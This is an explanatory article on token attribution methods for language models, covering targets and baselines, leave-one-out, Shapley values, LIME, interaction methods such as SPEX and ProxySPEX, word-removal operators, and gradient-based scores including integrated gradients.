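# Explaining which words and themes drive a language model's output

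## What does it mean to say that a word drove the output?

Token attribution is a family of methods for explaining the output of a language model, a program that computes probabilities for the next piece of a text. These methods give each word of the input a score for how much it contributed to a particular output. The score is usually positive if the word made the output more likely and negative if it made the output less likely. The resulting set of scores is also called a highlight explanation, saliency map or heat map, the last because software often shows the scores as shades of colour over the text.

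People want such scores for different reasons. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, takes fact-checking as a typical case, where users want to know how a model reached its verdict so they can decide whether to rely on it. Developers more often want to catch a model that does well on tests by exploiting accidental patterns in its training data. Both uses fail if the scores look right but don't reflect how the model produced its output, and much of the research on attribution concerns how to detect this.

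### From a sentence to a prediction

Suppose that a model receives the prompt "Classify sentiment. Text: a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie. Sentiment:". *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a paper on testing explanations, uses the same film-review phrase.

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model processes. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one may be two or more. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector, in a table that has one for every token in its vocabulary. At this stage, the vector for "seductive" is the same whatever text surrounds it.

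The vectors next pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a running sum, in which every layer adds the outputs of two blocks to the vector already at each position. The attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions, and the feed-forward block transforms the position's updated vector. A position's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After a few layers, the hidden state at "movie" can also carry a good deal of information about "gorgeous" and "witty".

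To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position, here the colon, by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This yields a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If "positive", "neutral" and "negative" were the only tokens and had logits of 6, 4 and 1, their probabilities would be about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. To write a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the prompt and repeats the process.

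The last step is simple, so it is easy to calculate how much each component of the final hidden state adds to a logit. It is harder to calculate how much each word adds. "Gorgeous" can affect the prediction at the colon only through attention, and over many layers its information is mixed with that of other words and passed through nonlinear functions. The model keeps no record of which part of the result came from which word, so an attribution method has to estimate it.

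An embedding model shares most of this machinery but returns a single vector for a whole text, often an average of the hidden states, instead of a next token. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) traces such sentence vectors to methods that made a word's vector depend on its context. Since the output is not a word or label, people usually want to explain the similarity between two texts, for instance the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which depends on the words of both.

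### What the question leaves open

"Why did the model answer *positive*?" has no definite answer until someone fixes a target, a baseline and a unit.

The target is the number being explained, such as the logit of "positive", its probability, or its lead over another label. The invented figures below show how much the explanation depends on the choice of target.

| Prompt | Logit of "positive" | Logit of "neutral" | Difference |
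|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Without the closing "Sentiment:" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Without "gorgeous" | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose we score each word by how much the target falls when we remove that word. If the target is the logit of "positive", "Sentiment:" scores 4.0 and "gorgeous" only 1.0. If the target is the difference between the logits of "positive" and "neutral", "Sentiment:" scores 0.1 and "gorgeous" 1.5. Both rankings are correct, but for different questions. "Why positive?" includes why the model produced a sentiment label at all, which is mostly due to the closing cue, "Sentiment:". "Why positive rather than neutral?" is only about the choice between two labels.

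Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, found the same pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the highest score to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb in "-ing". When Yin and Neubig asked why "barking" instead of "crying", the word "dog" raised the score, and when they asked why "barking" instead of "walking", the word "stop" did. They call the rejected alternative the foil. In the version of their method that erases words, the score of a word is

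(target with the word − target without it) − (foil with the word − foil without it),

which is the calculation behind the last column of the table.

A contrast also removes an ambiguity in the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so logits have no absolute scale, as Ferrando and colleagues point out. A word that raises every logit by 3 would get a large score for "positive" without making "positive" more likely. Such a shift doesn't affect the difference between two logits. It doesn't affect a probability either, but a probability also depends on the logits of every other token in the vocabulary.

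The baseline is the input that represents the absence of the text being explained. In Basu and Chakraborty's example, the model's score for "positive" is 0.78 with the full review and 0.50 with an empty review and the same instruction. The review therefore accounts for 0.28 of the score. The other 0.50 reflects the model's leaning towards the label without a review. A method that measured from zero would credit that 0.50 to the review's adjectives.

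One can remove a single word by deleting it, replacing it with other text, or substituting a vector. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) lists a vector of zeros, the average embedding, and the special tokens that models use for unknown or masked words. The choice usually affects the result. When Basu and Chakraborty keep only "gorgeous" and "seductive" and delete the rest, the score is 0.72; when they fill the gaps with words from other texts, it is 0.61. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that a removal score is meaningful only if the altered input resembles what the model was trained on. Otherwise, the change in output may reflect how the model extrapolates to unfamiliar text rather than the effect of the missing word.

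The unit of an explanation is whatever receives a score. Models process tokens, which can be pieces of words, so scoring tokens can give a different ranking from scoring whole words. If a tokenizer splits "gorgeous" into two pieces that score 0.5 each, both rank below an unsplit "witty" at 0.8, although "gorgeous" totals 1.0. Researchers usually add up the scores of the pieces, but removing both pieces at once may not change the output by the sum of their separate effects. The problem is worse in languages that a tokenizer handles badly. Basu and Chakraborty report an 8.1-fold expansion into tokens for Hindi in GPT-2, compared with 1.8-fold for French. They also found that this expansion did not predict how good the attributions were, so splitting is at most one of several factors in their quality.

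Larger units suit some tasks better. Sun discusses a fact-checking example where the claim mentions "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence mentions "Los Angeles County". A score on the pair of phrases can show that the model matched them, which scores on the words "USA" and "California" cannot. For long inputs, the unit may be a whole sentence, as in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026).

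### Presence, sensitivity and effect

"The word drove the output" can mean different things. The weakest reading is that information about the word is present in a hidden state. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. To look for sentiment, for example, they collect hidden states from positive and negative sentences, train the probe to tell them apart, and check it on sentences it has not seen. A high score shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it for its prediction, as Ferrando and colleagues stress. Madsen and colleagues cite work in which probes did well even on randomized embeddings. Because layers add to a vector rather than overwrite it, hidden states probably carry plenty of information that no later step needs.

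A second reading is that the output is sensitive to the word. Sensitivity is the rate at which the target changes when the word's embedding changes very slightly. It is measured by the gradient, a vector of such rates, one for each dimension of the embedding. Unlike presence alone, sensitivity depends on the model's computation. But the effect of a very small change is a poor guide to the effect of removing the word.

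Suppose a classifier turns a score *s* into a probability with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + *e*^−*s*). If "gorgeous" contributes 6 to the score and everything else contributes −1, then *s* is 5 and the probability of "positive" is 0.993. Without "gorgeous", *s* drops to −1 and the probability to 0.27, so the output depends heavily on the word. But the slope of the curve at *s* = 5 is only about 0.007, so small changes to the word's contribution barely affect the probability. Specialists call this insensitivity saturation, and Bastings and colleagues note that it can affect any well-fitted model.

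On the third reading, which is counterfactual, a word drove the output if the output would have been different without it. Madsen and colleagues write this as the target on the original input minus the target on the same input with the word replaced by a baseline. This reading comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by "because", and most readers probably assume a heat map shows it, whatever the method computed. But any doubt about the baseline also applies to the answer.

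Mixing up these readings has practical consequences. Bastings and colleagues applied four common methods to one film-review sentence and one classifier built on BERT, a language model from Google. One method gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth gave it a middling score. The method that ranked it first uses the length of the gradient, which can never be negative, while the two that ranked it last produce signed scores. At least part of the disagreement therefore arises because the methods measure different things. A developer who suspected that the classifier had tied an actor's name to a label would not know whether the sentence was evidence for or against that suspicion.

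### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of an explanation that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output.

An attribution can seem plausible to readers but be unfaithful to the model. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers of film reviews learn to largely ignore the prose when a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A heat map that highlighted "dreadful" and "tedious" in such a review would convince almost any reader, but it would misrepresent how the model reached its output.

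The reverse case needs a model whose behavior is known, and Bastings and colleagues built some. They invented tokens that never occur in normal text, inserted them into some of the training reviews, and labeled those reviews by a rule that depended only on the tokens. On test reviews containing the tokens, models trained on this data were almost always right, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. The first group must therefore have used the tokens to choose the label. For these models, an attribution that ranks a meaningless token first and scores "gorgeous" near zero is faithful, even though no person asked to mark the important words would have produced it.

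Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They also warn against treating usefulness as evidence of faithfulness. In their hypothetical example, a system's heat maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and make better decisions, even though every heat map misrepresents what the model relied on. Sun accordingly assesses utility, whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal, as a separate quality.

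This warning applies to the results for contrastive explanations. Yin and Neubig tested their scores on sentence pairs in which a known word determines which sentence is grammatical, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves". Contrastive scores identified that word better overall than ordinary scores, which did not always beat random numbers. This is encouraging, but the test compared the scores with the evidence a linguist would expect the model to use, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard it measures plausibility.

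Basu and Chakraborty tested three models on judging whether one sentence follows from another. They found almost no correlation between how much the top-scored words overlapped with words marked by human annotators and how well the same words did on a faithfulness test that alters the input. The correlations were all smaller than 0.04 in absolute value. With about 400 examples per model, they could have missed a weak link, but not a strong one.

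Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of looking for one that is always faithful.

### Training data and themes

Attribution to input words concerns the text the model is given when it makes a prediction, and it treats the model as fixed. Training data attribution looks for the training examples that most influenced the output or most resemble it.

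Some methods group words or hidden states into latent themes, such as praise, romance or cookery, and estimate how much each theme contributed to the output. A word can affect the output through more than one theme. "Seductive" in the film review is a term of praise, and it also suggests erotic content. Suppose the first theme adds 0.9 to the logit of "positive" and the second subtracts 0.6 because the training data contained many complaints about such films. The word's score is then only 0.3, which hides two larger, opposing effects.

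A theme can come from a collection of texts or from the model itself. A corpus topic is a pattern of words that tend to occur together in the texts, and it may have no counterpart in the model. An internal theme is a direction or cluster in the model's hidden states, which many papers call a concept. Madsen and colleagues define a concept as a quantity that the model computes with, paired with a description that a person can read. In their scheme, the logit of an output token is the sum of all the concepts' contributions plus a residual that no concept explains. Either half of the pair can be plausible without being faithful, since the quantity may play no part in the prediction, and a fluent description may be wrong about what the quantity represents.

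## What can be learned by removing words and watching the output change?

The most direct way to find out whether a word affected a model's output is to remove it and run the model again. Methods that do this need only the model's outputs, so they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret. They differ in which words they remove together and in how they turn the outputs into one score for each word.

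For a text of *n* words, let *v*(*S*) be the target when only the words in the set *S* are present. If *N* is the set of all the words, *v*(*N*) is the target on the complete text. The baseline, *v*(∅), is the target with every word removed. The method for removing words is a separate choice that the algorithms take as given.

Consider a review that consists of the words "not good", with the logit of "positive" as the target. Suppose that the model gives these values:

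| Words present | Logit of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "good" | 2.0 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 |

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out removes each word in turn from the complete text and puts it back before removing the next. The score of word *i* is

*v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*).

This takes *n* + 1 calls to the model, one for the complete text and one for each word. In the example, "good" scores −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1.0 and "not" scores −1.5 − 2.0 = −3.5.

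The negative score for "good" describes the model correctly, though it looks like a mistake: when "not" is already present, adding "good" lowers the logit from −0.5 to −1.5. However, the two scores add up to −4.5, while the complete text differs from the empty one by only −1.5. Leave-one-out therefore lacks completeness, the property that the scores sum to the target minus its baseline value, so its scores can't be read as shares of that difference.

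Removing one word at a time can hide the effect of redundant words. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and the logit is 0 without them and 2 with either or both. Removing just one leaves the logit at 2, so each word scores 0. Someone looking at the heat map would conclude that neither word mattered, although removing both would lower the logit to 0. A leave-one-out score of 0 shows only that removing that word doesn't change the output while the other words stay. Such redundancy is likely in film reviews, because reviewers who like a film tend to say so more than once.

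### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's gains fairly among its members. Here the members are words and the gain is the change in the target. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in random order, and crediting each word with the change in the target at the moment it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

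φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of words that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. The factorial factor is the proportion of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*.

The words in "not good" can be added in two orders. If "good" is added first, it raises the output by 2.0, and "not" then lowers it by 3.5. If "not" is added first, it lowers the output by 0.5, and "good" then lowers it by 1.0. Averaged over both orders, the contributions are +0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not". They sum to the total change in output, −1.5, as completeness requires.

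The sign of "good" flips because its Shapley value gives half the weight to a text that does not contain "not". Leave-one-out measures how the output would change if "good" were removed from this text, which is what someone who wants to edit the text needs to know. The Shapley value is the share of the total of −1.5 attributed to "good", averaged over every stage at which the word could have been added. Shapley values add up to the total, but the +0.5 for "good" does not match the effect of any edit, since adding "good" changes the logit by 2.0 when "not" is absent and by −1.0 when it is present.

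With the redundant pair, whichever word is added first gets the full 2 points and the other gets none, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 1. This is more informative than two zeros, but repetition still dilutes the scores. If ten words of praise were interchangeable in this way, each would get 0.2, and an unrelated word with an effect of 0.5 would rank above all of them.

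Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the best-known argument for Shapley values. They considered every explanation that consists of a baseline plus one number for each feature, and proved that only Shapley values have three properties:

- Local accuracy is their name for completeness.
- Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input scores zero.
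- Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every context, its score does not fall.

Leave-one-out fails on local accuracy. However, the theorem applies only once *v* is fixed, so it doesn't help in choosing how to remove a word. It also assumes that the explanation should be a sum of single-word scores, and separate scores for "not" and "good" can't show that the effect of "good" reverses when "not" is present.

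The exact calculation needs *v* for every subset of the words, which takes 1,024 calls for ten words, about a million for twenty and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. In practice, people estimate the values from a sample. Permutation sampling draws random orders, adds the words in each order and averages the changes. Each order takes about one call per word, so fifty orders for a 100-word text take about 5,000 calls. In the "not good" example, a single order gives "good" either +2.0 or −1.0 with equal chance. The standard error is 1.5 divided by the square root of the number of orders, so reducing it to 0.15 takes 100 orders. The changes along any one order always add up to *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅). Even a very poor estimate therefore satisfies completeness exactly, so a correct sum doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

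Permutation sampling wastes information, because each call contributes to the scores of only the two words on either side of it in the order. Maximum sample reuse uses every call for every word, roughly by comparing a weighted average of the sampled texts that contain the word with a weighted average of those that do not. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* that the variance of this estimator grows with the square of the target's value. A logit that stays near 20 whichever words one removes would therefore give noisy scores, even if no word moved it by more than 1.

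### LIME's local surrogate

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, replaces the model with a simple one that behaves similarly for texts close to the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed the following procedure for text:

1. Make a large number of altered copies of the text. For each copy, draw at random how many words to keep, then which ones.
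2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the cosine distance between copy and original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Fit a linear model *g* that predicts the model's output from which words are present, by minimising the sum of weight × (*v* − *g*)² over the copies. Allow at most *K* words to have a coefficient other than zero.

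Each word's score is its coefficient in the regression. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select *K* words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then refit the coefficients of those words by ordinary least squares.

The model runs once for each copy, whatever the length of the text, although a longer text needs more copies for equally precise coefficients. In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies and needed under three seconds on a laptop, but their model was a random forest. Running a large language model 5,000 times on a long prompt would take much longer.

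The two-word example has only four possible copies, so one can work out the fit by hand. With equal weights, the coefficients are +0.5 for "good" and −2.0 for "not", the same as their Shapley values. As σ shrinks, the empty text loses influence and the coefficients approach −1.0 and −3.5, the leave-one-out scores. If the complete text has weight 1, each single word ½ and the empty text ¼, the coefficient of "good" is exactly 0. So "good" can come out as favourable, unfavourable or irrelevant depending on σ, and users seldom set σ with a particular question in mind.

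The surrogate also fits badly here. With equal weights its intercept is 0.75, so it predicts 0.75 + 0.5 − 2.0 = −0.75 for "not good", where the model gives −1.5. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the original input, and suggested measuring the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. Random sampling adds further uncertainty. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that LIME users should consider such sources of uncertainty when deciding whether to trust an explanation.

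Lundberg and Lee found that a different weighting turns the same regression into a way of computing Shapley values. If a copy keeps *s* of the *n* words, its weight must be

(*n* − 1) / [ C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ],

where C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*, and there must be no limit on the number of words with a coefficient. The formula gives the empty and the complete text infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on both and so guarantees completeness. Lundberg and Lee call this method Kernel SHAP, and report that it needs fewer calls than permutation sampling for similar accuracy. They regard LIME's own weights as an arbitrary choice that breaks local accuracy, consistency or both. That is true, but a narrow kernel is a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know about small edits to this text, as long as they know that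 this is what they have asked.

Even a rough surrogate can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues used one to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's input was only a list of the words in a post, so removing a word still left an ordinary input. Removing words from a language model's input is less safe because the model depends on their order and grammar.

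### Interactions in long texts

Leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree about "not good" because the words interact. The interaction of two words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave over:

*v*("not good") − *v*("good") − *v*("not") + *v*(∅) = −1.5 − 2.0 + 0.5 + 0 = −3.0.

The example then has three numbers, 2.0 for "good", −0.5 for "not" and −3.0 for their interaction. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, which gives 2.0 − 1.5 = +0.5 for "good" and −0.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 for "not". Leave-one-out includes all of it in both scores, giving −1.0 and −3.5, which add up to −4.5 instead of −1.5 because the interaction is counted twice. For "superb" and "wonderful" the interaction is −2.0, so the Shapley value lowers each word's score from 2 to 1, and leave-one-out lowers it to 0.

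Interactions between words could be reported separately, but there are too many to check them all. A hundred words form 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that methods that check every possible group become impractical at around 20 inputs. SPEX instead relies on sparsity, the observation that only a few groups have a sizeable effect on a language model's output. In their running example, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which is puzzling because each word seems negative on its own. SPEX reports the pair as a double negative.

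SPEX first writes *v* as a sum of terms, one for each group of words. Each term has a fixed size, and its sign flips whenever one word of its group appears or disappears. (Mathematicians call this a Fourier transform.) Kang and colleagues then use an algebraic rule to choose the altered texts, so that they can combine the outputs into sums that each contain many terms but usually only one large one. To find the group that the large term belongs to, they repeat the measurements with a known set of words switched in every text. The term changes sign if its group shares an odd number of words with the switched set. After several such repetitions, the pattern of sign changes identifies the group, and a decoder like those used for messages sent over noisy lines can recover the group despite some errors.

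The number of calls depends on the number of large terms and only on the logarithm of the text's length. If the number of large terms stays the same, a 1,000-word text needs only 50% more calls than a 100-word text. But the number is high even for short texts. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 20,000 calls for 100 words and groups of up to five.

Kang and colleagues also tried SPEX on an altered trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to judge the statement "You should not pull the lever" and wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley scores attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX reported a harmful interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues took this as a sign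 that the model may be overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. This reading is plausible and more specific than the single-word scores could support, but they did not test it, for instance by rewording the puzzle without those four words.

ProxySPEX reduces the number of calls by relying on a stronger assumption about the interactions. Butler and colleagues found that when a group of words had a large term, the groups formed by leaving out one of its words usually had large terms too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns. A tree that splits first on whether "not" is present, and then on whether "good" is, can represent their interaction directly. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on randomly masked texts and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict its output from the masks. These are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those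 before it. ProxySPEX then extracts the interactions from the trees and keeps the largest. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the trees' accuracy on the film reviews and captioned images that Butler and colleagues examined.

ProxySPEX predicted the output on new masked texts as well as SPEX did, with about a tenth of the model calls. Across four datasets, two of them with texts of 256 to 512 words, its predictions were about 15% to 25% better than those of a linear model with single-word scores, which stopped improving as the number of calls grew. This is good evidence that interactions between words matter for these models. However, random masking removes about half the words of nearly every long text, so the comparison shows how well each method predicts the model's behaviour on such texts, not on the complete text or versions close to it. Butler and colleagues also point out that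 ProxySPEX's trees do poorly when a combination has a large effect and its parts have none, as with two words that mean something only as a pair.

An explanation computed from a proxy describes the proxy, which may still differ from the language model after extra calls to the model if trees can't match its behaviour. Thies and colleagues address this with ProxySHAP. They too fit trees to the masked outputs, but they calculate the trees' interactions with a faster exact formula. They then estimate the interactions in the residual, which is the difference between the model's outputs and the trees' predictions, and add them to the trees' interactions. In tests on 54 datasets, ProxySHAP usually came closer to the correct interaction values than ProxySPEX and other estimators did, often by orders of magnitude. Thirty-two of the datasets came from a tabular benchmark, and many of the models used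 on tabular data were tree ensembles, which favours a tree-based proxy. The researchers acknowledge this and report that ProxySHAP's advantage also held for language models and other networks.

The correction is less useful for long texts. For groups of *k* words in an *n*-word text, Thies and colleagues' bound on its variance grows in proportion to *n*^(*k*−1) divided by the number of calls. They recommend the correction for inputs of fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is much larger than *n*^(*k*−1). For groups of three in a 100-word prompt, the second condition requires many more than 10,000 calls. Most users with long prompts will therefore have to rely on the proxy without the correction.

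### What to put in place of a missing word

All of these estimators approximate some function of *v*, and *v* depends on what the model receives in place of a removed word. This choice can change the result, as Basu and Chakraborty's film review showed. The table below compares five removal operators on the word "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress".

| Operator | What replaces "never" | What may be unfamiliar to the model |
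|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing, and later words move up | Broken grammar, shifted positions |
| Mask token | A special token for a hidden word | The token, or a text full of them |
| Zero vector | Zeros in place of the embedding | A vector that belongs to no token |
| Value zeroing | Zeros inside the network | The hidden states that result |
| Second model's guess | A word that fits the context | Little, but the new word has its own meaning |

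The last column matters because the model may be reacting to the damaged sentence rather than to the missing word. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, share this concern with Madsen and colleagues. Deleting "never" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, so a change in the output probably reflects the new meaning. But if "acting" is deleted, the result is "Her never fails to impress", which isn't English, and the output may change only because the sentence is broken. One score in a heat map can therefore be less trustworthy than another.

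The choice of algorithm affects how much the scores depend on inputs unlike any the model has seen. Leave-one-out removes one word at a time, so the input stays close to the original. Shapley values measure a word's effect as the text is built up from nothing and give every stage equal weight, so about half of each score comes from texts missing more than half their words. Shapley values have better mathematical properties than leave-one-out, but they depend more on unfamiliar inputs.

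Mask tokens work well for models such as BERT, which learn by filling in masked words, though usually with only a small share of the words masked at once. Models that learn only to predict the next token of intact text have no mask token, so typing in a stand-in tests the effect of replacing a word with an odd one.

Replacing a word's embedding with a zero vector keeps the other words in their places, but it changes how later layers weigh them, because attention weights depend on the content at each position. Huang and Chan separate this change in attention from the loss of the word's information by running the altered input twice, once with attention recomputed and once with the weights frozen at their values for the original text. Recomputing attention shows how the model would handle the altered input, while freezing it isolates the information that the word supplied in the original run.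 But freezing also puts the network in a state that it might never reach by itself.

Value zeroing works inside the network and leaves the text unedited. An attention block's output at a position is a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token that the position can draw on. Setting one token's value vector to zero removes its term from the sum. The weights in that block don't change, because they are calculated from other vectors. The text stays grammatical, but later layers may still receive hidden states unlike any that real text produces. Huang and Chan also note that the method takes a lot of compute because it needs many runs of the model.

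ReAGent, a method from 2024, replaces words with ones predicted by a second language model, RoBERTa. The altered text reads naturally, but running the second model takes extra computation. The score measures the difference between the actual word and the words likely to appear in its place. If RoBERTa predicts the original word, nothing changes and the word appears unimportant, even if the first model relied on it heavily.

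Averaging over many natural replacements comes close to Lundberg and Lee's own definition of SHAP values, in which *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output given the words in *S*. Under this definition, a word that the classifier ignores can still get credit if it helps to predict a part of the text that the classifier uses. Take a classifier that looks only at the numerical rating in a review and gives a logit of −2 for low ratings and +2 for high ones. The review is "Dreadful. 3 out of 10." Suppose that when both parts are missing, low and high ratings are equally likely replacements, so the expected logit is 0. When only "dreadful" is present, 90% of natural replacements are low ratings, so the expected logit is −1.6. When the rating is present, the logit is −2 whatever else the review contains. The Shapley value of "dreadful" is then −0.8, which is 40% of the total, and that of the rating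 is −1.2.

Drawing the replacements without regard to context avoids this. "Dreadful" then scores 0 and the rating −2, which accurately reflects the classifier. But the altered texts include "Dreadful. 9 out of 10.", which few reviewers would write and the model may never have seen. Lundberg and Lee present independence between features as an optional assumption that simplifies the calculation. For text, where every word helps to predict its neighbours, this assumption also determines whether the scores describe the model alone or the model together with patterns in the language.

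Madsen and colleagues avoid the choice by training the model on texts with some words masked, so that it learns how to handle a missing word.

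## How are gradients, attention and other internal signals turned into word scores?

Removal methods must run the model at least once for every word. Someone who has the model's weights can instead score the words from a single run, using numbers the model computes along the way. Some methods use gradients, some use attention weights, and some divide the output among the parts of the network and trace each part's share back to the words.

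### Gradients

Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers also use to train models, goes through the model's operations in reverse and applies the chain rule of calculus at each one. One backward pass gives the gradient of the target with respect to every token's embedding, however long the text is.

The gradient for one token is a vector, so a method has to reduce it to a single number. It can use the gradient's length, or the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, which is called input times gradient. Suppose a token has the embedding (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.5). The gradient's length is about 0.58, but the dot product is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The two scores differ because the model is fairly sensitive to changes in the embedding's direction but much less sensitive to changes in its length.

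*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains input times gradient by analogy with a linear model, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature contributes. In a neural network, the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients. Multiplying it by the word's embedding estimates how far the target would fall if the embedding were replaced with zeros, assuming the gradient stays constant as the embedding shrinks to zero.

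That assumption fails under saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*),

which rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and is flat from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet moving *x* from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and there is no other input that could be responsible.

### Integrated gradients

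Sundararajan and colleagues' solution is to measure the gradient at every point between a baseline and the input, not only at the input. For an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the integrated gradient of dimension *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here *F* is the target, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. All the words move along the path together. A word's score is the sum over the dimensions of its embedding.

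In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals *f*(2) − *f*(0). This equality is called completeness, and it holds for almost any network because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change between its ends.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at several points. With five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 0.8 instead of 1. With 51 points it is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise users to check that the scores add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′) and to add points if they do not. This check is more useful here than for permutation sampling,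 where even very poor estimates have the right sum. But it only tests the arithmetic, so scores can pass it even if the path makes no sense for text.

Completeness also does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the minimum equals *x*₁ all along the straight path between them, so integrated gradients gives *x*₁ the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

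They do argue for the straight path. Any path that moves steadily from the baseline to the input gives complete scores, but they prove that only the straight one always gives equal scores to two inputs that have equal values and play the same part in the function. Later papers add similar proofs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. The proofs are therefore not evidence that the model behaves sensibly along the path.

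### Paths between words

The baseline for a word is usually a vector of zeros or the embedding of a padding token, and the point halfway between that baseline and "good" is a vector that belongs to no word. With a photograph and a black baseline, the halfway point is still a photograph, only darker. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an all-zero text is not a valid input, but they defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so that zero stands for unimportance. This supports the choice of baseline but doesn't make the gradients between the baseline and the word any more trustworthy.

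Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, bend the path so that it passes close to real words:

1. Among the nearest neighbours of the current word in the embedding table, choose one as an anchor.
2. Keep each dimension of the anchor that lies between the current word's value and the baseline's. In every other dimension, substitute a value one small step from the current word towards the baseline.
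3. Use the result as the next point on the path, and repeat the steps with the anchor as the current word.

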